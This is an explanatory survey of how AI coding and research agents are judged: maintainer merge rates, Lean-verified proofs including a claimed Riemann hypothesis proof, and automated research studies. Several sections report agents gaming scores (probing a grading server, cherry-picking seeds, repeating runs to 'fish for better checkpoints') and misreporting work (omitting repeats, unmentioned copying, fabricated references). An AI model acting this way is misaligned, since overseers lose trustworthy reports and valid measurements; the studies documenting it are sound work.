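On average, the merge rate was 35 percentage points below the test score, or 24 points below after adjustment. These figures imply that about 58% of the agents' attempts passed the tests and that maintainers would have merged about 23%, or 34% after adjustment.

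The adjustment is based on only 47 human changes, so the true approval rate for such changes could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%. METR's error margins don't include this uncertainty. Across that range, the gap would be between about 16 and 30 points, so it is real, but its size is uncertain. The gap also varied by project, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest.

Maintainers rejected changes for three main reasons. Some changes had poor code quality, such as needless length or a style that did not fit the project. Others fixed the problem but broke something else, and some passed the tests without properly solving the problem. The mix of reasons differed between models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mostly in code quality, and GPT-5's code quality was substantially weaker than that of the Claude models.

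METR warns against treating these results as a fixed limit on what agents can do. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor would normally revise a change after a review. Better instructions could probably prevent many of the rejections. But the review was lenient in one respect, because METR asked the maintainers not to require the agents to add tests. The newest model in the study was more than a year old by December 2026.

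The gap between test results and maintainers' decisions affects forecasts based on benchmark scores. One common measure is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with 50% success. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, METR estimated this length at about 50 minutes using the automatic grader and about eight minutes using the maintainers' decisions. METR also found some evidence that merge rates were rising more slowly than test scores, but this evidence was much weaker when METR counted only models that had been the best available at their release.

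METR's *Research Update*, an earlier and much smaller study published in August 2025, had similar findings. An agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. It passed the developers' tests, which it could not see, in 38% of attempts. METR's staff reviewed 15 of the resulting changes and judged none ready to merge.

Only four of those 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor or missing documentation. The staff estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each of the four. The original developers had needed 1.3 hours for a typical task, so the agent's work might still have saved time.

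### Newer models and stricter reviewers

More recent benchmarks try to include what a maintainer would look for. The data company Snorkel AI runs Senior SWE-Bench, which reports a "basic" solve rate and a "tasteful" one. The tasteful rate also takes account of design preferences and the score from a "taste judge". Ehrenberg (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench*, gives these results from July:

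| Model | Basic solve rate | Tasteful solve rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 56.8% | 15.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 46.5% | 29.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.8% | 25.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.5% | 17.4% |

A team that chose its model by the basic rate would pick GPT-5.5, whose code fell short on design most often. But taste in design is much harder to score objectively than correctness, and a different judge might have ranked the models differently.

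Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) tests whether code changes are fit to merge, using criteria written by open-source maintainers. A solution that fails any essential criterion scores zero, and the rest receive a weighted score. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 45.5% in October, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8% and Grok 4.7 with 28.6%. On an earlier version with smaller tasks and lower standards, the same three models scored 54.6%, 53.3% and 47.6%, so the harder version separated them more clearly. These percentages are average scores, not the share of changes that maintainers would accept. Cognition also sells its own coding agent, Devin.

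### Tests that agents write themselves

Most programming tasks come without a finished test suite or an original program to copy, so agents often write tests as they go. These tests can still catch many errors because their results come from running the code and don't depend on the model's judgment of it. For example, if an agent writes a loop that should add up a whole list but stops one item early, its own test checking that 1, 2 and 3 add up to 6 will fail.

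A test written by the agent cannot expose a misunderstanding that also shaped the program. One task in METR's earlier study was to write a function that cuts text by visible characters. A family emoji looks like one character, but the computer stores it as four emoji with three invisible joining characters between them. An agent that treated it as four characters would write a function that splits the family up and a test that counts the split as correct, so the test would pass. The developers' tests included this emoji and would have caught the mistake.

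Suppose, for illustration, that 30% of an agent's first drafts contain a slip and 10%, independently, rest on a misunderstanding of the task. Then 63% of drafts are correct. If the agent's own tests expose every slip and the agent repairs them all, the figure rises to 90%. More tests based on the same understanding of the task can't raise it further.

The expected answers therefore need to come from a source other than the agent. In MirrorCode, the agent can invent its own inputs, but the original program supplies the outputs, so any input affected by a misunderstanding will reveal it. Ju's agents had a similar check in the brute-force search for neighbouring points, but they still missed an error because their tests never tried the settings where it occurred.

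Another option is to test a property that every correct program must have. For instance, decompressing a compressed file must return the original, and an agent can check this without knowing what the compressed version should look like. But a program that leaves every file unchanged would also pass, so the agent needs a second test to check that the files get smaller.

Even tests with correct answers can miss failures that appear only when features are combined. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gives agents visible tests that check one feature at a time, then scores their programs on held-out tests that combine the same features, as users would. For example, a text tool might sort and number lines correctly as separate tasks, but number them before sorting when a user asks for both. The benchmark measures how far agents satisfy the visible tests without meeting the user's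 goal. Zhao and colleagues consider this problem urgent because agents now write more code than any developer can review, which leaves the test suite as the main form of oversight.

A misunderstanding also becomes harder to remove as a program grows. Orlanski tested Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex on problems in which each step adds new requirements to the agent's existing program. One problem was to build a tool for analysing digital circuits. The work was perfect for the first three steps, but errors then appeared in areas such as input checking and the reporting of results. They persisted because every later step built on a wrong assumption made at the third or fourth step.

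More recent models have the same difficulty. Snorkel AI publishes results for a benchmark of this kind with 36 problems and 196 steps. GPT-6 Astra, at a very high effort setting, met the core requirements at 69% of the steps but passed the strict standard at only 16%. Claude Opus 5.5, at medium effort, reached 74% and 14%.

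## Machine-checked proofs: a yes-or-no criterion

When an agent writes a mathematical proof in a language that software can check, the check is an independent criterion more reliable than any test suite, because a proof covers every case, not just the inputs somebody chose to test. But the check returns only yes or no, so a proof with one missing step gets the same result as one that is entirely wrong.

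### How Lean checks a proof

Mathematicians used computers to check proofs long before language models could write them. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) lists the four-colour theorem and the Kepler conjecture among the results with computer-checked proofs. Lean is now the most popular language for this among mathematicians. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) chose it mainly for Mathlib, its large library of verified mathematics.

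A theorem in Lean consists of a formal statement and a proof. Here is a very small one:

`theorem apply_rule (P Q : Prop) (h : P → Q) (p : P) : Q := h p`

The statement is everything before `:=`. It takes two claims P and Q, a proof h that P implies Q, and a proof p of P, and concludes Q. The rest, `h p`, is the proof term. Lean treats a proof that P implies Q as a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q, so applying h to p gives a proof of Q. If the proof term were only `p`, Lean would report a mismatch, because p proves P and the statement requires Q.

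For longer proofs, authors write commands such as "simplify this equation", and Lean expands them into a proof term. A small program called the kernel then checks every step of the term against the rules of logic, so a bug in a command can't make an invalid proof pass.

A bug in the kernel could make Lean accept an invalid proof. De Moura (2026) writes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that AI agents are very effective at finding such bugs, and Lean's developers published two reports on them in August 2026. Lean now comes with four additional kernels. One of them, con-leche, has a proof that its method never accepts a contradiction, provided that set theory is consistent. It checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds.

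### Lemmas, gaps and error messages

An agent can still see some of its progress. Lean accepts the word "sorry" in place of a missing proof, so the agent can state several lemmas (intermediate theorems), confirm that together they imply the main theorem, and then prove them one at a time. Within each lemma, error messages help the agent find faulty steps. Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) shows an unfinished proof that the square root of 2 is irrational, with the faulty step marked by Lean on line 14.

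Checking lemmas separately can save a lot of work. Suppose a proof needs 30 lemmas and an agent gets each one right half the time. The chance of getting all 30 right in a single attempt is about one in a billion. If Lean checks each lemma and the agent keeps the correct ones, the agent needs an average of 60 attempts at individual lemmas to finish the proof.

Anthropic reports that Claude proved 29,500 intermediate theorems while producing the first complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The work took 11 days and produced 13 million lines. Mathematicians had known a proof since the 1990s, so Claude did not have to discover which lemmas would lead to the theorem.

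On an open problem, neither the number of proved lemmas nor the number of remaining gaps is a sound objective function. Splitting one hard gap into three easier ones is progress, yet it raises the number of gaps. An agent can also reduce a theorem to a single lemma by choosing one that restates the theorem. If a lemma is false, no proof can close its gap.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

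The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, says that every zero of the zeta function has real part 1/2, apart from a known set of "trivial" zeros. The zeta function encodes the prime numbers, and Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the hypothesis implies the best possible bound on how far the count of primes can stray from its expected value.

Mathematicians did have a graded measure of progress, the share of zeros proven to lie on the line. But even a share of 100% would not settle the question, because infinitely many exceptions can make up a share of the total that shrinks to zero, as the square numbers do among the whole numbers.

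According to Anthropic, a Claude model failed to resolve the hypothesis in August 2026 but produced a new result about the zeta function as a by-product. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* judged the hypothesis "no closer to being solved". On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof found with Claude.

The main evidence of who did what is Alpöge's own account, much of which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge had been trying to combine two ideas that worked in a simplified setting, and he guided the work to a similar situation in the real problem. Claude supplied many of the later ideas and, in his words, "far outpaced me near the finish line". The timeline runs from 6 October, when OpenAI announced a related argument, to 16 November. Claude compiled it afterwards,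 so it is not an independent record.

Alpöge published the claimed proof as 17 million lines of Lean, without a paper. Torres (2026) notes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Eight days before the release, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard set out four questions for judging AI-written Lean code in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered all four the day after the release and certified the proof as correct.

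| Question | Check |
|---|---|
| Does the formal statement express the hypothesis? | It was already in Mathlib, and experts had vetted it |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same exported proof |
| Does the code prove that statement? | Two independent tools compared the theorem with Mathlib's version |
| Is the proof valid, or does it exploit a bug? | Lean's kernel and several other checkers accepted it |

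The formal statement of the hypothesis was independent of both Alpöge and Claude, since Loeffler and Stoll had described it for Mathlib the year before in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025). The checkers ran on an exported copy of the proof, so any malicious code in the original files could not interfere.

According to de Moura, Claude wrote one of the checkers, con-leche, and proved it consistent, both under heavy human supervision. But the certification did not depend on con-leche, because Lean's official kernel and third-party checkers also accepted the proof.

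Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, repeated the checks at the University of Waterloo. All 175,187 files compiled, and the proof used no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones. On 25 November, Luke Sernau, colleagues at Anthropic and Claude posted a version with about 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of the original length. It proves the same five theorems, which also cover the generalized hypothesis for a wider family of functions. Six kernels accepted it in a five-hour run.

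### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

By 6 October, OpenAI had released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or partial results for 372 problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model attempted about 4,000 problems. OpenAI claimed full solutions for 63% of the 372, or about 6% of those attempted. The average result took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

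OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. About 45% of the 722 manuscripts came with Lean code, but none of these three did, as Buzzard confirms on Xena. The withdrawals are therefore not examples of a machine-checked proof failing.

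They also provide little evidence of how well Lean protects against errors. The three withdrawals came from one mistake, and more than half of the manuscripts had no Lean code, so the mistake could easily have fallen among those by chance. The reason to trust the checked proofs more is how the kernel works.

OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts. The changes included repaired proofs and corrected statements, according to the Chinese financial news site 金融界 (*OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议*, 2026).

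A paper can come with Lean code that does not check its main result. Buzzard found that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise. As of mid-November, many of the manuscripts with code had not gone through all four of Buzzard's tests.

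### Does the formal statement say what was meant?

The kernel checks that a proof establishes its formal statement, but people must judge whether that statement expresses what they meant. Buzzard gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, so setting a, b and c to 0 makes the statement false.

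That mistake would be noticed, because Lean should reject any proof of a false statement. A mistake that makes a theorem too easy is more dangerous. Suppose the author had accidentally required a, b and c to be odd. The sum of two odd numbers is never odd, so the statement would be trivially true, and Lean would accept a short proof of it.

Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis is short enough for experts to inspect, given the library's definitions. Other statements are much harder to check. A proposed formal version of the Hodge conjecture needs more than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib. The company Axiom has a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully.

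Buzzard writes that the best evidence that Axiom's statement is right is that the code proves it. If the list omitted a group, the theorem would be false and the proof should fail. The proof is weaker evidence against definitions that are too broad, because a theorem that allows too many groups can still be true. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) supports large-scale formalization but warns that doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage.

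A valid Lean proof also does not guarantee that an accompanying written proof is correct. When a model translates a written argument into Lean, it can replace a faulty step with one that works. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) found that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow does not correspond to the written proof. A reader who trusts the theorem because of Lean still has to check the written proof.

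### Correct before anyone understands it

Nobody fully understood the Riemann proof when the Lean community certified it, and Alpöge had not yet mastered much of the surrounding mathematics. The day after the release, Rubinstein posted a guide to the proof, written with Claude, Codex and Gemini, and a day later he posted a 265-page second version. That version derives the hypothesis from one main inequality and reduces the inequality to 13 further claims, but it proves none of them outright.

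Some mathematicians want to understand a proof as well as have it certified. The mathematician Benjamin Friedman accepts theorems verified in Lean, but in Proofs and Prompts he calls this "basically an appeal to authority" until one has studied the proof. Torres reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects distilling the ideas in the Riemann proof to take years.

A readable proof is easier to understand than Lean code but harder to check. On the day Alpöge released the Lean code, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the generalized hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. An expert had already spent months on the manuscript. According to Torres, within about eight hours readers using AI models had written to Vakil about problems in the argument.

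Lean also can't determine whether a result is worth having, because it accepts any valid proof, however dull the theorem. Leech and colleagues count 90 of OpenAI's results among the 500 most important open problems, but AI models produced that ranking. According to 金融界, a group of mathematicians that opposes AI's role in the field objected that nobody had asked for the work and urged colleagues to stop cooperating with OpenAI.

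### A verdict without a score to climb

Hill climbing can't begin with a bare theorem and a pass-or-fail check, because every failed proof scores 0 and the first proof to score 1 ends the search. Searches for numerical constructions don't have this problem, because even a small improvement, such as a slightly denser packing, raises the score.

The check is still useful as a filter. Suppose a model attempts 4,000 problems, solves 300 and writes convincing but wrong proofs for the rest. If reviewers accepted every correct proof but also 2% of the wrong ones, they would accept 74 false results, about a fifth of all the results they accepted. Provided the formal statements were right, a reliable checker would remove all 74, even if it wasn't used to find the proofs. OpenAI appears to have used Lean this way. It released many manuscripts without Lean code and promised to add more formal proofs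 as it obtained them.

Lemmas make proving a theorem partly like local search, because each proved lemma stays proved and later work can build on it. But Lean can confirm only that a set of lemmas would imply the theorem, not that anyone will be able to prove them. In the Riemann proof, Alpöge chose the direction by analogy with a simpler problem, and Claude suggested many of the steps. The proof is a clear case of progress with an independent criterion but without a single score that rose as they got closer, although an expert helped to guide it.

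Once a valid proof exists, its number of lines can serve as a graded score. An agent can try to shorten the proof, keeping a change only if the kernels still accept it, much as Shopify's agent made Liquid faster while its tests kept passing. The shorter Riemann proof shows how much room for improvement there can be. But length is a poor measure of clarity. Sernau's team also produced an edition meant to be readable, which has about 300,000 lines, four times as many as the compact one.

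## Research tasks with and without a fixed score

Most research has no proof checker to verify it and no single score to improve. Researchers choose a question, design experiments and interpret the results, and other researchers judge whether the work was sound and worth doing. In 2026, several groups gave whole research projects to agents. In some projects, software could compute a score, while in others the agents had to decide what would count as a good result.

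### A strong student with a weak teacher

People may one day have to supervise AI models more capable than they are. Researchers study a small version of this problem, called weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model stands in for the person. The weak model labels training examples, with some mistakes, and a stronger model learns from those labels. The aim is for the stronger model to do much better than the weak one.

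The score is the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (a − w) / (s − w).

Here w is the weak model's accuracy, s is the strong model's accuracy when it trains on correct labels, and a is the strong model's accuracy when it trains only on the weak model's labels. If w is 60%, s is 80% and a is 70%, the PGR is 0.5.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave this problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. The weak model had 0.5 billion parameters and the strong one had 4 billion. The task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people had preferred. Each agent could invent methods, write code and train models in its own isolated workspace, and the agents shared their findings on a forum. They could send predictions as often as they liked to a server that held the correct answers and returned the PGR.

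Two of the researchers had already spent seven days tuning four published methods, and their best result was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, with 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000. The comparison favors the agents, because they could invent methods while the researchers only tuned existing ones. The agents also had about seven times as many working hours, if the researchers worked eight hours a day, though each agent hour cost only about $22.

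Some of the methods were unusual. One, which reached 0.75, trained the student on only half of the examples, favouring those whose weak labels were consistent with how the strong model already grouped similar examples.

In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the agents did best when each started from a different direction, even a vague one. Without assigned directions, they soon settled on similar ideas, though they still reached almost three times the human result. He et al. saw proposals narrow similarly in their version of autoresearch. Anthropic's agents were also less effective when they had to follow a fixed sequence of steps. When they could plan their own work, they tested an idea with little compute before running full training.

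### Gamed scores and new datasets

The server never revealed the correct labels, but agents could infer some of them from its scores. Each example had only two possible labels, so an agent could change one prediction, submit again and see whether the PGR rose. Agents used this trick on the five examples they were least sure about. Another trick was to train with many random seeds, keep the luckiest model and use it to train the next one.

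The researchers also prepared a maths task and a coding task, which were even easier to game. In the maths task, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so it ignored the weak teacher. In the coding task, where the model had to judge whether a program was correct, agents simply ran the program. These shortcuts also worked on separate sets of harder problems, so testing on those sets did not expose them.

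Wen and colleagues disqualified these entries, but nobody on the team had predicted any of the tricks. Limiting submissions stopped the tricks only when the limit was extremely strict, about ten submissions over hundreds of hours. The team used the chat task for the main search because it was the hardest to game.

The 0.97 is still optimistic, since the same test data had guided the search. A better test applied the two methods to maths and coding, with new settings but no changes to the methods. The best method reached 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding, about twice the human result on coding. The other reached 0.75 on maths but made performance worse on coding, because it relied on the strong model's untrained guesses, which were poor for code.

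When the team tried one method at production scale, on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training software, it improved the result by only 0.5 points, which could have been noise. Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues report that it had reached 0.78 in the search, so the 0.97 method appears to be untested at production scale. The tested method needs the strong model to have clear preferences before training, which it lacked on the production data. Wen and colleagues think a better way of eliciting those preferences might have helped.

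### Seventy-seven records

The human result in that comparison came from a week's work by two people. The NanoGPT speedrun tracks human progress over a much longer period. Contestants compete to train a small language model to a fixed validation loss in the shortest time on eight H100 processors. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. On average, each record made training 4% to 5% faster.

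In April 2026, METR graded the idea behind each record as "shallow" (such as changing a setting or upgrading a library), "moderate" (takes expertise to adapt), "deep" (new or far from obvious), or a "breakthrough" (new research that others widely adopt). The shallow and moderate records together account for a 21-fold speedup, so the deeper ideas added a factor of only about 1.5. But this factor understates the value of the deeper ideas. The third record introduced Muon, a new rule for updating a model's weights, which developers later used to train the far larger models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5.

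Agents share credit with people for four of the records, all set between late 2025 and early 2026. METR graded all four as shallow or moderate. One of the agents, Station, found that the compiled program had been ignoring a setting, a bug that human contestants had missed for months.

Four records are too few to show that agents have shallower ideas than people. If one in five recent human records were deep, four human records chosen at random would all be shallow or moderate 41% of the time. The public list also leaves out failed attempts, and nobody outside the teams knows how much compute the agents used or how much guidance people gave them. METR adds that the agents' models may have learned relevant ideas from public code, and that tricks that work on a small model may not help a large one.

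Later models seem to have gone further in a similar race to train an image classifier. According to *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Claude Fable found the fastest solution. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mainly cut training from 10.5 passes through the data to between 9.0 and 9.75, a change the post classes as shallow on METR's scale. Fable also did the most score gaming, which the title calls "specification gaming".

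Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes a larger experiment, in which 18 models made 153 runs on a version of the NanoGPT race that focuses on optimisers. Some runs lasted eight days. The planned set of runs includes failures, which the public list of records leaves out. But Prime Intellect is not convinced that methods from such a race would be useful in training real models.

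### Matching a published discovery

An agent can win a speedrun by making many small adjustments, but InnovationEval, a test by Epoch AI, requires a new idea. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the test's first version, in which Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a technique for the later stages of training a language model. The technique had to beat a strong existing method.

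The point of comparison was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human-designed method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither agent had seen the SDPO paper or had internet access. The agents had to raise benchmark scores, which gave the task a numerical measure, but researchers also reviewed whether the methods were new and whether the gains were real.

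Fable 5's technique brought no improvement. Sol's technique achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but it slowed training considerably. Owen and Bye put the figure at 15% after adjusting for time and counting only legitimate changes. Even that gain seems to have come from copying methods Sol already had.

Both agents made their results look better than they were. When progress stalled, they repeated nearly identical training runs and reported the lucky ones. Single noisy runs can cause the same error in autoresearch, but here the agents did it knowingly. Fable 5 wrote that its repeats were "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). Its report mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's report omitted them.

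The models had difficulty carrying out a known idea as well as finding a new one. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 came out later and had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. Astra got the highest score of any model by partly rebuilding SDPO, but did not mention this in its report. Fable 5.1 tried to build SDPO and gave up after several bad results. In another trial, Fable 5 was given the full text of the paper. None of the three models matched the original.

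The comparison uses only one discovery, so it gives limited support for a general conclusion. It also sets a high standard, because SDPO worked and the comparison leaves out researchers' failed attempts at similar ideas. A typical human team with the same 3,000 hours might not have matched SDPO either.

### Twelve weeks, 936 agents

*A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes the broadest experiment without a common score. In autumn 2026, 35 laboratories ran 936 agents for twelve weeks, about two thirds of them on Claude models. People chose the topics and budgets but were not supposed to write code or edit papers. The agents wrote 936 studies, mostly about small open-weight language models, reviewed one another's work and founded a journal.

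The organisers had two Gemini models compare 202 of the studies with similar human-written papers, without showing the models who had written each one. On a ten-point scale, the agents' studies scored 2.01 points higher for experimental rigour and 2.08 higher for matching their claims to the evidence. The human papers scored 0.39 higher for novelty and 0.30 higher for significance. The agents' overall lead came entirely from one laboratory, which had a structured process for replicating results. Studies from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from the human papers.

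A closer comparison covered continual learning, the problem of teaching a model new things without making it forget old ones.

| Continual learning | 125 agent studies | 166 human papers |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, metric or problem | 20% | 90% |
| Proposed a fix that beat the strongest existing method | 11% | 76% |

Selection widens this gap, because the human papers had all been accepted at leading conferences, which favour new methods that beat old ones, while the agents' archive included everything they wrote. The agents also had less reason to look for a winning method, because their community gave negative results the same credit as positive ones. But selection probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Where people and agents had asked the same question, only the people turned the answer into a method or benchmark that others could use. Times Higher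 Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026) likewise reports more rigour and far fewer new concepts in the AI scientists' work than in human work.

The agents often misread their own results. In 68% of the 552 summaries that reported no significant effect, they treated this as proof that no effect existed, even though a small experiment can easily miss a real one. In one case, agents plotted thousands of errors from an overloaded service and presented them as a "collapse" in a model's ability to improve itself.

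Language model referees were better at finding errors when they could run code. Those that read only the text caught the flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts, but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions. A guest editor then turned 276 criticisms into scripts and ran them on the original data. Of the 156 major criticisms, 77 overturned the main conclusion, as did 24 of the 120 minor ones. These studies had no overall score, but many of their individual claims could be checked independently.

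This experience also casts doubt on the novelty ratings. The organisers tested 21 set-ups in which a model judged text alone, and all of them failed a simple check using text with scrambled words. The two Gemini judges also read only text. In an older test, *MLRC-Bench*, language models' ratings of a method's innovativeness did not match its performance. The counts for continual learning are therefore better evidence of a lack of new ideas than a difference of 0.39 points is.

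### One hundred and seventeen papers

In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave agents even more freedom. In their set-up, ResearchArena, each agent received a field of computer science and short general advice, then chose a question, ran experiments and wrote a paper. Three agents each made three attempts per field across 13 fields, producing 117 papers at an average cost of about $9.

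An automated reviewer assessed every paper from the manuscript alone. The three agents also reviewed the papers, with access to the code and results. Finally, two of the researchers inspected each paper and its files. They focused on whether the reported work was real and complete, because they considered novelty too subjective.

| | Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | Codex (GPT-5.4) | Kimi Code (K2.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
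| Average score from the manuscript alone | 5.45 | 4.93 | 4.24 |
| Papers that did not match their results or code | 31% | 5% | 77% |
| Papers with fabricated references | 36% | 8% | 72% |
| Papers with too few experiments | 26% | 41% | 82% |
| Papers that departed from the planned experiments | 18% | 21% | 33% |

Claude Code's manuscripts scored between the averages for rejected and accepted papers at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. This is only weakly encouraging, because the reviewer barely distinguished the two groups. It gave accepted papers an average of 5.59 and rejected ones 5.34, a gap of 0.25 points, while human reviewers had put them 1.52 points apart.

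When the reviewers could see the files, Claude Code's average score fell by 0.85 points and Codex's by 0.42. Zhang and colleagues concluded that none of the 117 papers was good enough for a top conference. Codex was the most honest of the three, partly because it attempted less. It planned about six experiments per paper, compared with 13 for Kimi Code, and often presented its work as a pilot study. Giving Codex eight faster processors did not improve its papers, so a lack of computing power was not the main obstacle.

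Experimental rigour was the agents' weakest point here, but in the later study the Gemini judges rated the 936 agents above people on it. Those agents checked their work more thoroughly, including with a ledger that linked 1.92 million reported numbers to the files behind them, and their lead over people came from the one laboratory with a replication process. This suggests that rigour depends heavily on how people organise the work. The later study may also have used better models, and its judges could not see the code.

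Opus 4.6 far exceeded the human result in the weak-to-strong experiment, where it had a score to raise, but wrote no paper of conference standard in ResearchArena, where it had no such score. The score was only one of several differences between the two studies. The weak-to-strong agents had $18,000 to spend on a single problem, tools prepared by experts, and other agents to learn from. ResearchArena spent about $9 per paper and judged the papers by the standards of a leading conference, a much higher bar than the weak-to-strong human result, which two people reached in a week of tuning.

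### Are tasks that are easier to check easier to complete?

Everyday research work offers another test. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how well coding agents do the tasks that the company's own researchers give them. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main estimates:

| Tasks | Completed without human help, March 2026 | October 2026 |
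|---|---|---|
| Would take a person two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Would take a person four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing inference and serving code, which runs a finished model for users.

Ease of checking does not seem to determine success on these tasks. The agents were more than three times as likely to succeed at monitoring training runs as at work on serving code, although serving code is easier to check. Software can test and time it, and agents have done well with similar evaluators on schedulers and kernels, whereas deciding if an odd bump in a training curve calls for action often takes judgement.

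The difficulty of the work probably matters more here, and a good check doesn't remove it. Serving code has many connected parts, and a change that passes its tests can still fail under heavy use. Monitoring mostly involves recognising familiar patterns, and if most runs go well, an agent that always reports "no problem" will usually be right. A good check also let the agents in earlier examples try hundreds of changes and keep the best, whereas these figures measure whether an agent finished an assigned task.

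Two types of task are not enough to settle the matter, especially because researchers choose which tasks to give agents. They may hand over routine monitoring and only the most awkward serving code, or the reverse. The completion rates also exclude cost. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that some researchers' agents cost up to $23,000 a day.

### Is research taste improving?

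Many researchers think agents' main weakness is taste, the ability to tell which questions and experiments are worth pursuing. If taste is improving quickly, results from even a few months ago may be poor guides to current agents. ResearchArena used models that had several successors by December 2026, and even InnovationEval's main results predate GPT-6 Astra. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities needed for AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

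*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measured one part of taste, the choice of experiments. In each of eight tasks, the model under test designed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent ran the experiments for every model so that programming skill wouldn't affect the comparison. Overall, Claude Opus 5.5 exceeded the human baseline, which was the best expert attempt at each task. Its "compute multiplier" was 2.3, meaning it could reach an expert's score with about 43% of the experimental computing, though the plausible range was wide, from 1.15 to 4.37. Opus 5.5 also cost about a thirtieth as much per run as the experts.

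The multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. Their final scores have doubled about every 14.6 months throughout. Both trends can be right because, where further progress takes a great deal of computing, a slightly better result can be equivalent to a large saving in computing. In every task, though, people had chosen the problem and how to score it.

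In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) also tested the choice of problem in political science. The newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to come up with better questions. Designing a study to answer a given question is close to what TasteVal measures, so the two results agree.

Anthropic suggests that agents may not need much taste if experiments are cheap enough. They can try many directions, including ones an experienced researcher would dismiss, and several of the weak-to-strong methods came from directions the researchers had expected to fail. This approach depends on a reliable way to recognise successes. The 936 agents made many attempts, but in controlled trials, seeing one another's scores made them converge on an early leader.

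Some agents have chosen questions and found sound answers. *Collaborative AI agents for autonomous experimental research with solid-state quantum spins* (Arai, 2026) describes agents that studied quantum spins in diamond. They worked out how many calibration settings they needed to predict the spins' response to a family of microwave pulses, then designed an experiment to test the answer. The first measurements agreed with the prediction, but the agents found that the signal had drifted and treated the result as inconclusive. They changed the procedure but kept the same standard for success, and the new measurements met it. These agents responded to a favourable result much better than those in InnovationEval did, though this was a single investigation in one laboratory.

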